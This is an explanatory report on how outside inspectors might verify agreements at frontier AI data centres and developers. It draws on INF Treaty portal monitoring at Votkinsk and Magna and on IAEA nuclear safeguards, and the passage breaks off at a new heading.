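# On-site inspectors and resident observers at frontier AI facilities

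## What would inspectors at an AI facility be there to check?

On-site inspection of frontier AI would involve sending outsiders into the places where companies build the most capable AI models, to check whether the owner keeps a promise about what it builds. Inspection is an old practice in arms control. American and Russian inspectors have counted warheads on each other's missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors to nuclear and chemical plants. Many inspectors visit for a few days, while a resident inspector lives near a site and watches it continuously. For AI, foreign inspection of either kind is still a proposal. Researchers disagree about how much an inspector could learn, how much inspection would burden the host (the state or company whose site is inspected) and whether governments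 would ever allow it.

### The data centre and the company

A frontier AI facility usually consists of two places. The data centre is a large building or campus with racks of specialised chips, the power and cooling to run them, and a fast network that lets thousands of them work on a single calculation. The company's offices house the people who decide what the chips calculate, along with their code, experiment logs and plans. The two are often in different cities. They often have different owners too, because many AI developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies, which the policy literature calls compute providers.

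*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats inspections of data centres and of AI developers as separate methods. In a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with the host's declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. At the developer, they would read code and records and interview key staff. A host could cheat by hiding hardware or doctoring logs in the data centre, or by moving the forbidden project to an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

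Ownership matters because an inspector needs permission to enter, and a developer cannot give it for a cloud company's building. A government also cannot give it for a building in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on where the chips are.

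### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The first stage, pre-training, has usually been the largest. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to programming tasks. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing the weights.

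Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a training run uses. It follows from quantities that an inspector could in principle establish:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × running time in seconds

The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. A hall of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^18 a second in total, so it would reach 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A hall with 1,000 such chips would need more than nine months.

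Most inspection proposals start with the hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute is physical, so outsiders can detect and measure it, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. But the same chips can often do pre-training, post-training and inference, so inspectors who count them can work out the limits of what a host could have done, but not what it did.

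### Three kinds of promise

What inspectors look for depends on what the host has promised. The proposals contain three main kinds of promise: to give notice of large training runs, to stay under a ceiling, and to refrain from certain work.

The mildest rule an inspector might enforce is a notice requirement. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's version, a developer would tell its own government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm that notice had been given before letting the developer use its machines. The rule would at first apply only to large runs, which spares smaller firms, and it could grow into a licensing system. An inspector would look for large runs that nobody had announced, and would not need to know much about the model itself. This is difficult because finding properly announced runs is no evidence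 that there were no unannounced ones.

The simplest ceiling limits the training compute of a single run. Wasil and colleagues also consider limits on a data centre's total capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use a compute ceiling as one of their main test cases in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they acknowledge that it is a stand-in. They write that states might ideally approve each model based on a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe), but AI safety was too poorly understood for them to analyse such a rule in detail.

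The number of operations used in training is known to be an imperfect proxy for a model's capability. Better algorithms get a more capable model out of the same number of operations, so a ceiling that looks strict one year may be loose the next. A developer can also add capability in post-training or by using more compute for inference, and Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover both. Developers could also split a training run among many sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, and it assumes that developers can do this with hardly any loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as giant ones.

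A limit on model capabilities would target what people actually fear. To check compliance, someone would have to test the model, confirm that it was the one in use, and protect both the model and the test questions from theft. Scher and Thiergart found all of these tasks difficult and noted in 2024 that the science of such tests was at an early stage.

The most far-reaching rules that inspectors might check are bans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would restrict the scale of training and stop research they consider dangerous, while keeping access to current, safe applications. Wasil and colleagues mention narrower restrictions on which training data or algorithms a developer may use, and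 agreements to keep advanced AI out of nuclear systems. A ban on research is the hardest to inspect because developing a new idea may take few chips, so inspectors would have to look for evidence in code, internal documents and what staff remember.

The table sets out roughly where an inspector would look in each case.

| Promise | In the data centre | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Large jobs missing from the register | Plans and run logs that match the notices, or fail to |
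| Ceiling on training compute | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Records that add up to the declared total |
| Ceiling on capability | Whether the tested weights are the weights in use | Test results and how staff obtained them |
| Ban on certain work | Unlicensed code running on the chips | Code, research records, interviews |

Researchers disagree about how much of this anyone can check. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in a data centre, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their approach relies on special verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they can run checks without exposing the contents. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical tools need years of development, but argue that greater access, such as physical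 inspection of data centres, can often substitute for the missing tools. If they are right, the case for inspectors is strongest in the years before the hardware is ready. But inspections could not replace the tools for most of the promises in the table if inspectors can establish only how many chips a host has, and little about their use.

### Forms of presence

The lightest form of on-site presence is the scheduled visit, in which inspectors arrive on an agreed date and compare what they see with what the host has declared. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, mostly to count specific hardware, and Wasil and colleagues regard it as a suggestive precedent for data centres. Scheduled visits leave the site unobserved the rest of the time, and a host that knows the date can hide violations before inspectors arrive.

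A short-notice visit gives a facility less time to hide or remove evidence. The best-known kind is the challenge inspection, which a state can demand under the OPCW's chemical weapons rules when it suspects a violation.

Other forms are continuous. Portal monitoring keeps constant watch over a site's exits and perimeter, without general access to the inside. It would suit the aim of keeping declared chips in their data centre, which is one purpose Scher and Thiergart give for counting chips and installing cameras. It would do little to protect or trace weights, since those can be sent out over a network. The most demanding form is a resident inspector with inside access, who could walk through the data centre at any hour or, at the company, read records on any working day. Wasil and colleagues describe a data-centre version in which inspectors are always present to catch violations such as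 hardware tampering. They cite the START I treaty, which also provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

A host can narrow any of these forms through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits such as covered equipment and fixed routes. Routine inspection of every form starts from a declared site, a facility that the host has listed under an agreement and opened to inspection. To look for undeclared data centres, states can use their national technical means, which are their own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites that detect the heat of a large computing hall. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a search for hidden buildings would be reliable and would rather track the chips from the factory onward.

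### Who sends the inspectors

How much an inspection reassures a rival government would depend on who employs the inspectors. The rival's own inspectors would give it the most direct assurance, because it chose them and they report to it. For the same reason, the host would have the most cause to suspect them of spying.

An international agency stands between the two sides. The usual model is the IAEA, which checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. But setting up an agency does not automatically give inspectors access. Wasil and colleagues note that the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detailed procedures for inspecting areas of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but its members cannot request such an inspection until the treaty enters into force. Similarly, the July 2026 signing of an agreement on a global AI organisation, reported in China Daily's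 *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), does not by itself show that inspectors will get access to AI facilities.

A domestic regulator doesn't need a foreign government's consent and can often compel a company to give inspectors access. Its findings may satisfy the country's own citizens, but a rival government has less reason to believe them, particularly if the regulator's government also wants the company to win.

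Private evaluators enter by agreement with the company. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Some companies have gone further and taken in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work with access close to an employee's. These arrangements can show what an insider can see, but they carry no obligation towards another state, and the company can usually set their terms.

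### Why a rival would want to know, and where matters stand

Two governments that would both prefer slow, careful development to a race will probably race anyway if each fears above all being the only one to slow down and neither can check on the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Harack and colleagues argue that effective verification can turn such deadlocks into workable compromises. Wasil and colleagues would want verification to give reliable warning of cheating before the cheating side has gained a meaningful advantage. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo. Fear of attack is another motive, since adversaries who want to harm a rival may target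 its data centres, a danger that Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* addresses. Some governments may not need such assurance. Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might manage with domestic regulation alone, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of its model weights.

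No public agreement in force in December 2026 appears to provide for foreign inspectors at AI sites. The United States and China have so far agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November they also reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Research is also at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper of 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and work with the authorities and the industry.

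## How did resident inspectors work at missile plants under the INF Treaty?

From July 1988 to May 2001, American inspectors lived near a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and watched its gates. Over the same period, Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, near Salt Lake City in Utah. Each side could post up to 30 inspectors, who kept watch day and night but could not enter the plants. No earlier arms control agreement had put either country's arms factories under continuous inspection.

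The inspectors' rights came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Most inspections were visits to missile bases or to the sites where the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Only the posts at Votkinsk and Magna were permanent. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet* (1987) reproduces the treaty and its inspection protocol, which regulates both posts in detail.

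The two countries had little trust in each other at the start. In 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed an American officer who served under Roland Lajoie. Lajoie later headed the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States set up in January 1988 to carry out the treaty. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989), he marvelled that "we can literally put our arms around an SS-25 missile".

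### Why Votkinsk needed a permanent post

The SS-20, the missile that most worried NATO, was a mobile weapon with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The treaty ended its assembly at the Votkinsk plant, but the plant kept assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose range put it outside the ban.

The two missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. A long-range missile consists of stages, sections with their own rocket motors that fire one after another. The treaty allowed each side to build a new missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned one. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the inspection agency's official history, explains that the SS-25 used this exception. Its first stage resembled the SS-20's, and it left the plant in a similar railcar, sealed in a launch canister of similar size and weight. The main difference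 was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was also 3.07 metres long instead of 2.87, and American inspectors were at Votkinsk largely because of this difference in length.

American negotiators had pressed particularly hard for the permanent post. The United States wanted to be sure that no SS-20s were leaving the plant to form a secret force, as Lajoie explained in a 1988 talk, *The INF Treaty*. Satellites could photograph a railcar but could not measure a rocket stage inside a closed canister. The treaty also gave each side short-notice inspections, at first 20 a year, but these excluded missile production plants. Even if the plants had been included, a railcar could have left between visits.

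Satellites helped check the missiles once they reached their bases. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs at an SS-25 base and display the missiles. The Soviet Union had to comply within six hours and leave everything in view until twelve hours after receiving the request. The United States used all six requests in the first year, according to the Los Angeles Times. The inspection post at the factory was therefore one of several overlapping checks on the same missile.

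The United States was not building any permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty required it to open an agreed former missile plant instead. That plant was Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The Soviet inspectors there were therefore looking for a product that the plant had already stopped making. The official history gives reciprocity as the reason for choosing the site.

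### What happened at the gate

The host first had to rearrange the site so that outsiders could watch it. It had to maintain an agreed perimeter and designate a single portal, with no more than one road and one railway line, at most 50 metres apart. Every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, or the longest stage of one, had to leave through that portal. The site could have only two other exits, where the inspectors could install sensors. Aircraft could land inside only in an emergency, and only after the host had told the inspectors. At Magna, the former Pershing area lay within a large complex that still made other rocket motors. The Hercules company put a double fence nine feet high around 185 acres of it, and the United States built a special road out.

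Inspectors had the right to patrol the perimeter. The Americans began patrolling the 4.7-kilometre perimeter at Votkinsk on their first day there. The Soviet team usually walked the two-mile fence around the plant it monitored at random times. An early American shift at the portal consisted of a duty officer and three inspectors.

Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the plant, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile. At Votkinsk the threshold was the size of an SS-20 canister. This left a loophole, because an SS-20 without its front section was 14 metres long and smaller than its canister. In May 1988 the Soviet side promised that nothing between those two sizes would leave the plant, and the American side agreed not to inspect anything smaller than a canister. Closing the loophole therefore depended on the Soviet promise, although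 inspectors measuring vehicles might have noticed a suspicious load.

The host had to declare every larger and heavier shipment before it reached the portal and state whether it contained a missile. If the host said it did not, inspectors could look inside the vehicle. If they found a container or covered object big enough to hide a banned missile, the host had to prove that it was something else, so the inspectors did not have to identify unfamiliar equipment themselves.

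If the host declared a missile, the inspectors climbed into the railcar and measured the canister while escorts watched and certified the figures. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015), Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at Votkinsk, recalled shimmying along the canister to measure it. The protocol also let inspectors look inside a canister eight times per calendar year, though the official history gives the limit per treaty year, which ran from June. For this, the railcar went into a special building, where the host removed the front cover but left the missile in place. Lajoie admitted that inspectors had trouble seeing past the third stage to the second, the one that mattered, so his agency was negotiating over an instrument that could reach inside and measure the second stage.

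Eight openings a year were enough to threaten large-scale cheating but not to catch a single hidden missile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plant ships 80 missiles in a year and inspectors open eight canisters at random. If one of the 80 is a banned missile, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten are banned, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (70/80 × 69/79 × … × 63/73) ≈ 67%

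Inspectors could open up to eight missile canisters a year. A country that wanted a useful secret force would need many missiles, so inspectors would probably catch it within a year or two. But the United States wanted to check more than a sample, so it used CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine. A cable pulled the railcar through the machine, and inspectors measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The protocol did not limit the number of scans, although the Los Angeles Times mistakenly applied the limit of eight a year to them.

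At the end of each month, the inspection team had three days to write a factual report in English and Russian. It listed the number of vehicles that had left with a declared missile or stage of the relevant size, along with the measurements and any photographs. The host could add comments, the team leader and an escort signed, and each side kept a copy. The reports gave both governments the same figures to work from, although they did not settle disputes.

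The Americans relied much more on technology than the Soviet team, as the table shows.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant made | SS-25s, and earlier the banned SS-20s | Rocket motors, until 1987 for the banned Pershing II |
| Smallest object of interest | An SS-20 launch canister | A Pershing II first stage, 3.68 m long and 1.02 m across |
| Perimeter | 4.7 km | About 3.2 km |
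| Cameras in mid-1989 | 28 | 4 |
| Main measuring tools | Infrared scanner linked to a computer, and X-rays from 1990 | Tape measure and a striped pole |
| Where inspectors lived | In a compound beside the plant | In an apartment complex about 13 km away |

The Soviet method seems to have been adequate at Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week and hardly any could have held a Pershing stage. Some American officials told the Los Angeles Times that their own side had at times engaged in technological "overkill", with complex instruments causing delays.

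### Life under escort

The host country had considerable control over which inspectors came and where they went. Each side submitted a list of proposed inspectors, and the other could strike any resident inspector off it within 20 days. Inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission, and the host could require the escorts to go with them. At Votkinsk, the 30 Americans lived on about two and a half acres. By 1992 they had to request outings a day in advance, and their hosts often refused.

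Life was easier in Utah, where the Soviet inspectors spoke at service clubs and went to sports events, though they always had American escorts and never visited private homes. The United States built them apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court for $1.6 million. At both sites, the inspecting side paid for its inspectors' housing, food and transport, while the host paid for escorts and precautions. At Magna there were about as many American escorts as Soviet inspectors, according to Lajoie, and the Hercules company trained all its employees in security.

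The protocol also protected the inspectors. Hosts could not arrest them, enter their living quarters or read their papers, and had to let them telephone their embassy. In return, hosts could examine every piece of equipment on arrival and impound anything that could serve a purpose other than inspection. Hosts also had the right to be present whenever inspectors looked into a canister.

Most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, which provided up to 23 technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks. The agency supplied a commander, a deputy and a few treaty specialists. A permanent post needed people who could repair a sensor in a Russian winter as much as it needed missile experts. The first team started work in July 1988, about seven months after the treaty was signed. It used simple tools at first, and CargoScan was not in regular use until 20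 months later. This supports, at least for missiles, Scher and Thiergart's argument that physical access can substitute for tools that are not ready.

### What the inspectors could not see

American inspectors at Votkinsk could not follow an SS-25 through the assembly halls, count unfinished missiles, or check what the plant kept in storage, and the protocol gave them no right to search incoming deliveries. In theory, workers could have assembled an SS-20 and left it in a hall without the inspectors knowing, even though the treaty banned production as well as possession.

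The inspectors' inability to see inside the factory was tolerable because a missile has little military use there. To reach a missile unit, it had to leave the factory, and the only way out was past the inspectors. The Soviet Union could therefore protect its production methods without making the United States less certain about what it most wanted to know.

However, the monitoring system could not detect missiles that had left the plant before the inspectors arrived. Votkinsk had also assembled the SS-23, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s, and the United States learned that three of Moscow's allies owned such missiles. There were 72 of them, all undeclared. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred them before the treaty entered into force. Hafemeister (2005) recounts in *Presidential Report to the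 Congress* that American officials concluded the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the matter less clear, because West Germany had a comparable arrangement with the United States for its Pershing missiles.

The post did not cover other factories either. The treaty provided for continuous monitoring wherever a country assembled a missile with a look-alike stage, and Votkinsk was the only Soviet plant listed. A government that wanted to cheat would have had good reason to do it somewhere else. Defending the X-ray machine, Lajoie said its purpose was to rule out "a missile inside of a missile", an SS-20 in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. But he accepted that cheating was not very likely at the one Soviet site where 30 Americans lived permanently.

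### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

CargoScan, the most intrusive equipment at either site, was late. The treaty required the host to enable the other side to set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, by December 1988. But the machine, which used 9-million-electron-volt X-rays and cost between $6 million and $14 million, did not exist when the treaty was signed. Senator Jesse Helms, an opponent of arms agreements with Moscow, complained publicly about the delay. American technicians installed the last components in January 1990, and the United States declared the system ready in February.

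The Soviet side disagreed and raised questions about safety, joint operating procedures and storing the scans on magnetic tape. Lifflander recalled that Soviet officials also worried that strong X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal design details. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and a memorandum of December 1989 already authorised both the machine and the way his team planned to use it.

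There are good reasons to think the Soviet concerns were genuine. The treaty allowed the machine to scan only a slice of the missile, but according to the Los Angeles Times, even that could have revealed details of the motor and perhaps the composition of its fuel. Months before the dispute, American officials had privately told the newspaper that Soviet requests for test results were reasonable. Genuine concerns would not necessarily have entitled the Soviet side to withhold a missile from scanning after it had signed the memorandum. The two governments had agreed that the United States could use the machine, but not on who would decide when it was ready.

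On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. Inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but Soviet officials refused to move it to the X-ray building. Both sides agreed to park it in another building in the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. Lifflander remembered guards putting their rifles on the floor and inspectors tossing a foam football. He rejected a claim by two Washington Post columnists that the guards had drawn pistols on the Americans.

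The plant's managers told the Americans that the Defence Ministry was fining them for the delay and that the fines had reached $27,000. On 9 March the Americans had the canister opened, as the protocol allowed, and shone flashlights along the missile. They saw three stages, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviet side then took the railcar away without a scan, over American objections. Two more railcars with missiles left Votkinsk the same day after manual inspection only, bringing the total number of unscanned missiles to three.

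Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days with the people who ran the site and agreed on changes to the procedures. The changes met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to do. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning the railcars.

Lifflander wrote in The Moscow Times that Washington called the breach an "ambiguity" at the time, not a violation. A presidential report to Congress in March 1993 later included the refusal, which it put at ten days, in its list of Soviet violations of the treaty. Hafemeister judged that none of the six violations on that list was militarily significant, and attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. His judgement seems right for CargoScan, because three missiles could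 not have changed the military balance, and inspectors had measured all three railcars and looked into at least one canister. The list also contains no case of a banned missile leaving Votkinsk.

That record is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the inspectors would have caught a determined cheat. The Soviet Union was destroying its SS-20s while Americans watched, and it may have had no wish to build more. The X-ray machine may not have been essential either. From January 1995, American monitors also worked at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range weapons that did not permit X-ray imaging. According to the fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* from DTRA, the inspection agency's successor, they instead measured and looked at canisters and recorded a unique identifier on each missile. Their task was somewhat different, though,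 because START limited the number of missiles and did not ban the SS-25.

### How each site disciplined the other

Nearly every right in the treaty applied to both sides, so the Soviets could demand at Magna whatever the Americans demanded at Votkinsk. In the first year, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. The two colonels who took turns commanding the American post frequently flew to Magna when they were home to see how the United States was treating the Soviet inspectors. Lajoie liked the fact that his agency both inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors, which meant that the people who wrote requests to the Soviet side also had to consider what it would be like to receive them.

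The arrangements were reciprocal even in small details. Each host built permanent housing for the other's inspectors, and the two teams moved in about two weeks apart in April 1989. Each side also had the right to install an imaging system and scales. The Soviet Union chose not to install an X-ray machine at Magna, and the United States did without rail and road scales at Votkinsk, but both kept the right to install them later. An American official tempted to overuse the X-rays at Votkinsk would have had to consider that the Soviet Union could install its own machine outside the American rocket plant at Magna.

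If, after the treaty's second year, neither country assembled a missile with a look-alike stage for 12 consecutive months, both would lose the right to continuous monitoring. In practice, the Soviet inspectors could stay in Utah only as long as Votkinsk kept making SS-25s. Production continued, and both posts remained until the inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001.

Reciprocity was of limited use in enforcing compliance. The United States had more to learn at Votkinsk than the Soviet Union had at Magna, Utah, so threatening to close the Soviet post there would have carried little weight. When the Soviet side refused the X-rays in March 1990, the United States protested and sent a team of experts. The wider relationship seems to have mattered more, since the two governments were negotiating START and both wanted to show that inspection worked.

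The same principle also made the United States, which had mainly thought of itself as the inspector, more cautious about asking for inspection elsewhere. By mid-1989, neither side had caught an inspector doing anything illegal, but one American official predicted in the Los Angeles Times that negotiators would pay more attention in future to the "Red-on-Blue dimension", meaning the drawbacks of having Soviet inspectors in the United States.

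### One large object, few exits, one question

The inspectors' task was manageable mainly because the missiles were large. An SS-20 was more than 14 metres long, and even a Pershing II first stage was as long as a small car. Few vehicles could hold either, so inspectors could ignore almost everything else that passed them. Size also made it possible to restrict traffic to a few exits, because a plant can run with a single road and railway line for its largest loads and two other exits for everything else, with modest inconvenience.

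The question was equally narrow, since inspectors only had to establish whether a missile was an SS-20. They could do this by counting its stages and measuring one of them, without finding out how accurate the missile was or where the army meant to send it. The ban also made the answer easy to interpret, because even one SS-20 would have been a violation once the deadline for destroying them had passed. Under a treaty that sets a ceiling, inspectors have to know the total. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials expected counting under START to be much harder for this reason.

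A missile had to leave the plant to be used, so the two governments could keep inspectors out of the building. An AI model can be used without leaving the data centre, so inspectors at the gate could track hardware but would learn little about what the host was doing with it.

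## How do nuclear and chemical inspectors work around commercial and military secrets?

Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA and chemical inspectors from the OPCW have to go inside the plants they inspect, whereas the INF inspectors worked from the gate. Civilian plants hold uranium, plutonium and toxic chemicals for legitimate reasons, and a government might be able to make weapons from them without moving anything conspicuous through a gate. Companies keep trade secrets inside these plants, and governments sometimes keep military ones there. Both agencies have had decades to work out how much their inspectors need to see.

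### How the IAEA keeps account of nuclear material

Most states have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Each must accept the IAEA's checks, which the agency calls safeguards. The state first declares all its nuclear material and where it is. It also submits the design of each plant, including the layout and the expected flow of material. For new plants, the IAEA wants the first details as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors then compare the drawings with the actual building, which NTI's *Treaty Verification* calls design information verification.

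The next step is bookkeeping. The IAEA divides a plant into zones called material balance areas, and the operator measures whatever enters or leaves each zone. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator also measures everything inside. The inspectors can then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies because inspectors can count them. It is almost never exactly zero in a plant that handles liquids or powders, since every measurement has an error and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors check the operator's records against the state's reports, and weigh and sample some of the material themselves.

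The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might cheat. It could overstate shipments or waste, remove amounts of material small enough to look like measurement error, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Cameras watch places such as the ponds where reactors store spent fuel. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nothing unusual, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. According to an IAEA bulletin, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. An older American Nuclear Society fact sheet lists 1,563 cameras and 137 facilities that the IAEA monitored remotely.

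Bookkeeping of this kind reveals fairly little about how a plant works. Inspectors need to know how much plutonium went into a process and how much came out, but usually not the temperatures, recipe or yield that give a company its advantage. The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state have the IAEA read sensitive design documents on the state's own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. The state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, which inspectors then treat as a closed box, measuring what flows in and out. This is similar to portal monitoring for a single room. It works because the amount of plutonium does not change inside the box, apart from slow and predictable radioactive decay.

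### Eight kilograms, one month

IAEA inspectors must be able to detect the removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material, a numerical threshold set at roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals are the periods within which inspectors should detect the sudden removal of that amount. The IAEA derived them from estimates of the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else.

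| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

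Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

These numbers are open to criticism because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and later designers needed less. The deadlines are also loose for the most dangerous materials. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's own principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. For plutonium metal, the one-month detection goal is about three weeks longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the components before inspectors were due to notice. The IAEA allows itself even longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

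Even so, such a standard is a great advantage. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, which is set by physics and changes slowly. Baker (2023) adds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on one ingredient and largely ignore bomb designs. Compute is the nearest equivalent in AI, and chips are easier to count than plutonium solution, but nobody can give a number of operations below which a dangerous model is impossible.

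### Continuous inspection at a reprocessing plant

Accountancy is weakest at the plants that handle the most material. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Japan built one at Rokkasho with a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That much fuel contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities.

Suppose that the uncertainty of the annual balance (its standard deviation) is 1% of the plutonium that passes through, which is a realistic figure for such a plant. This comes to 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a loss, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty:

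3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

An annual balance alone could thus miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. A monthly balance reduces the uncertainty to about 7 kg and the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring what is still in the tanks. This is a large improvement, but 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take a little each month.

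In 2003 Japan acknowledged that a smaller reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had recorded 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than had been calculated. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained. Accounting alone could not prove their explanation, though it may well be right.

At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, the IAEA planned to have inspectors present whenever the plant operates. It became involved during construction, when inspectors could still look at pipes that would later sit behind thick concrete in intense radiation. Instruments measure the level and density of the solution as it moves from tank to tank, and cameras and radiation detectors monitor the points where fuel enters and plutonium leaves. Inspectors send samples to a laboratory on the site, which saves the weeks it would take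 to ship plutonium to Austria. The IAEA shares the laboratory and much of the equipment with Japan's own safeguards inspectorate, so it needs ways to verify that nobody has altered the data.

The standard agreement limits how much inspection a state has to tolerate. For a plant of this kind, the yearly ceiling in inspector-days is 30 × √E, where E is the larger of the stock and the annual throughput in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, so Rokkasho's ceiling would be

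30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,700 inspector-days a year

An inspector-day is at most eight hours on site, so the ceiling allows about seven shifts a day. That is just enough to keep two inspectors in the plant around the clock.

Continuous presence gives inspectors a chance to notice signs that someone might be exploiting the measurement errors, such as an unexplained transfer between tanks or a sample taken from the wrong place, but it does not remove the errors. There is little evidence of how well this works at full scale. Rokkasho's owner ran tests with real spent fuel from 2006 but has postponed commercial operation many times, so the complete system has not been through years of normal production.

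### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

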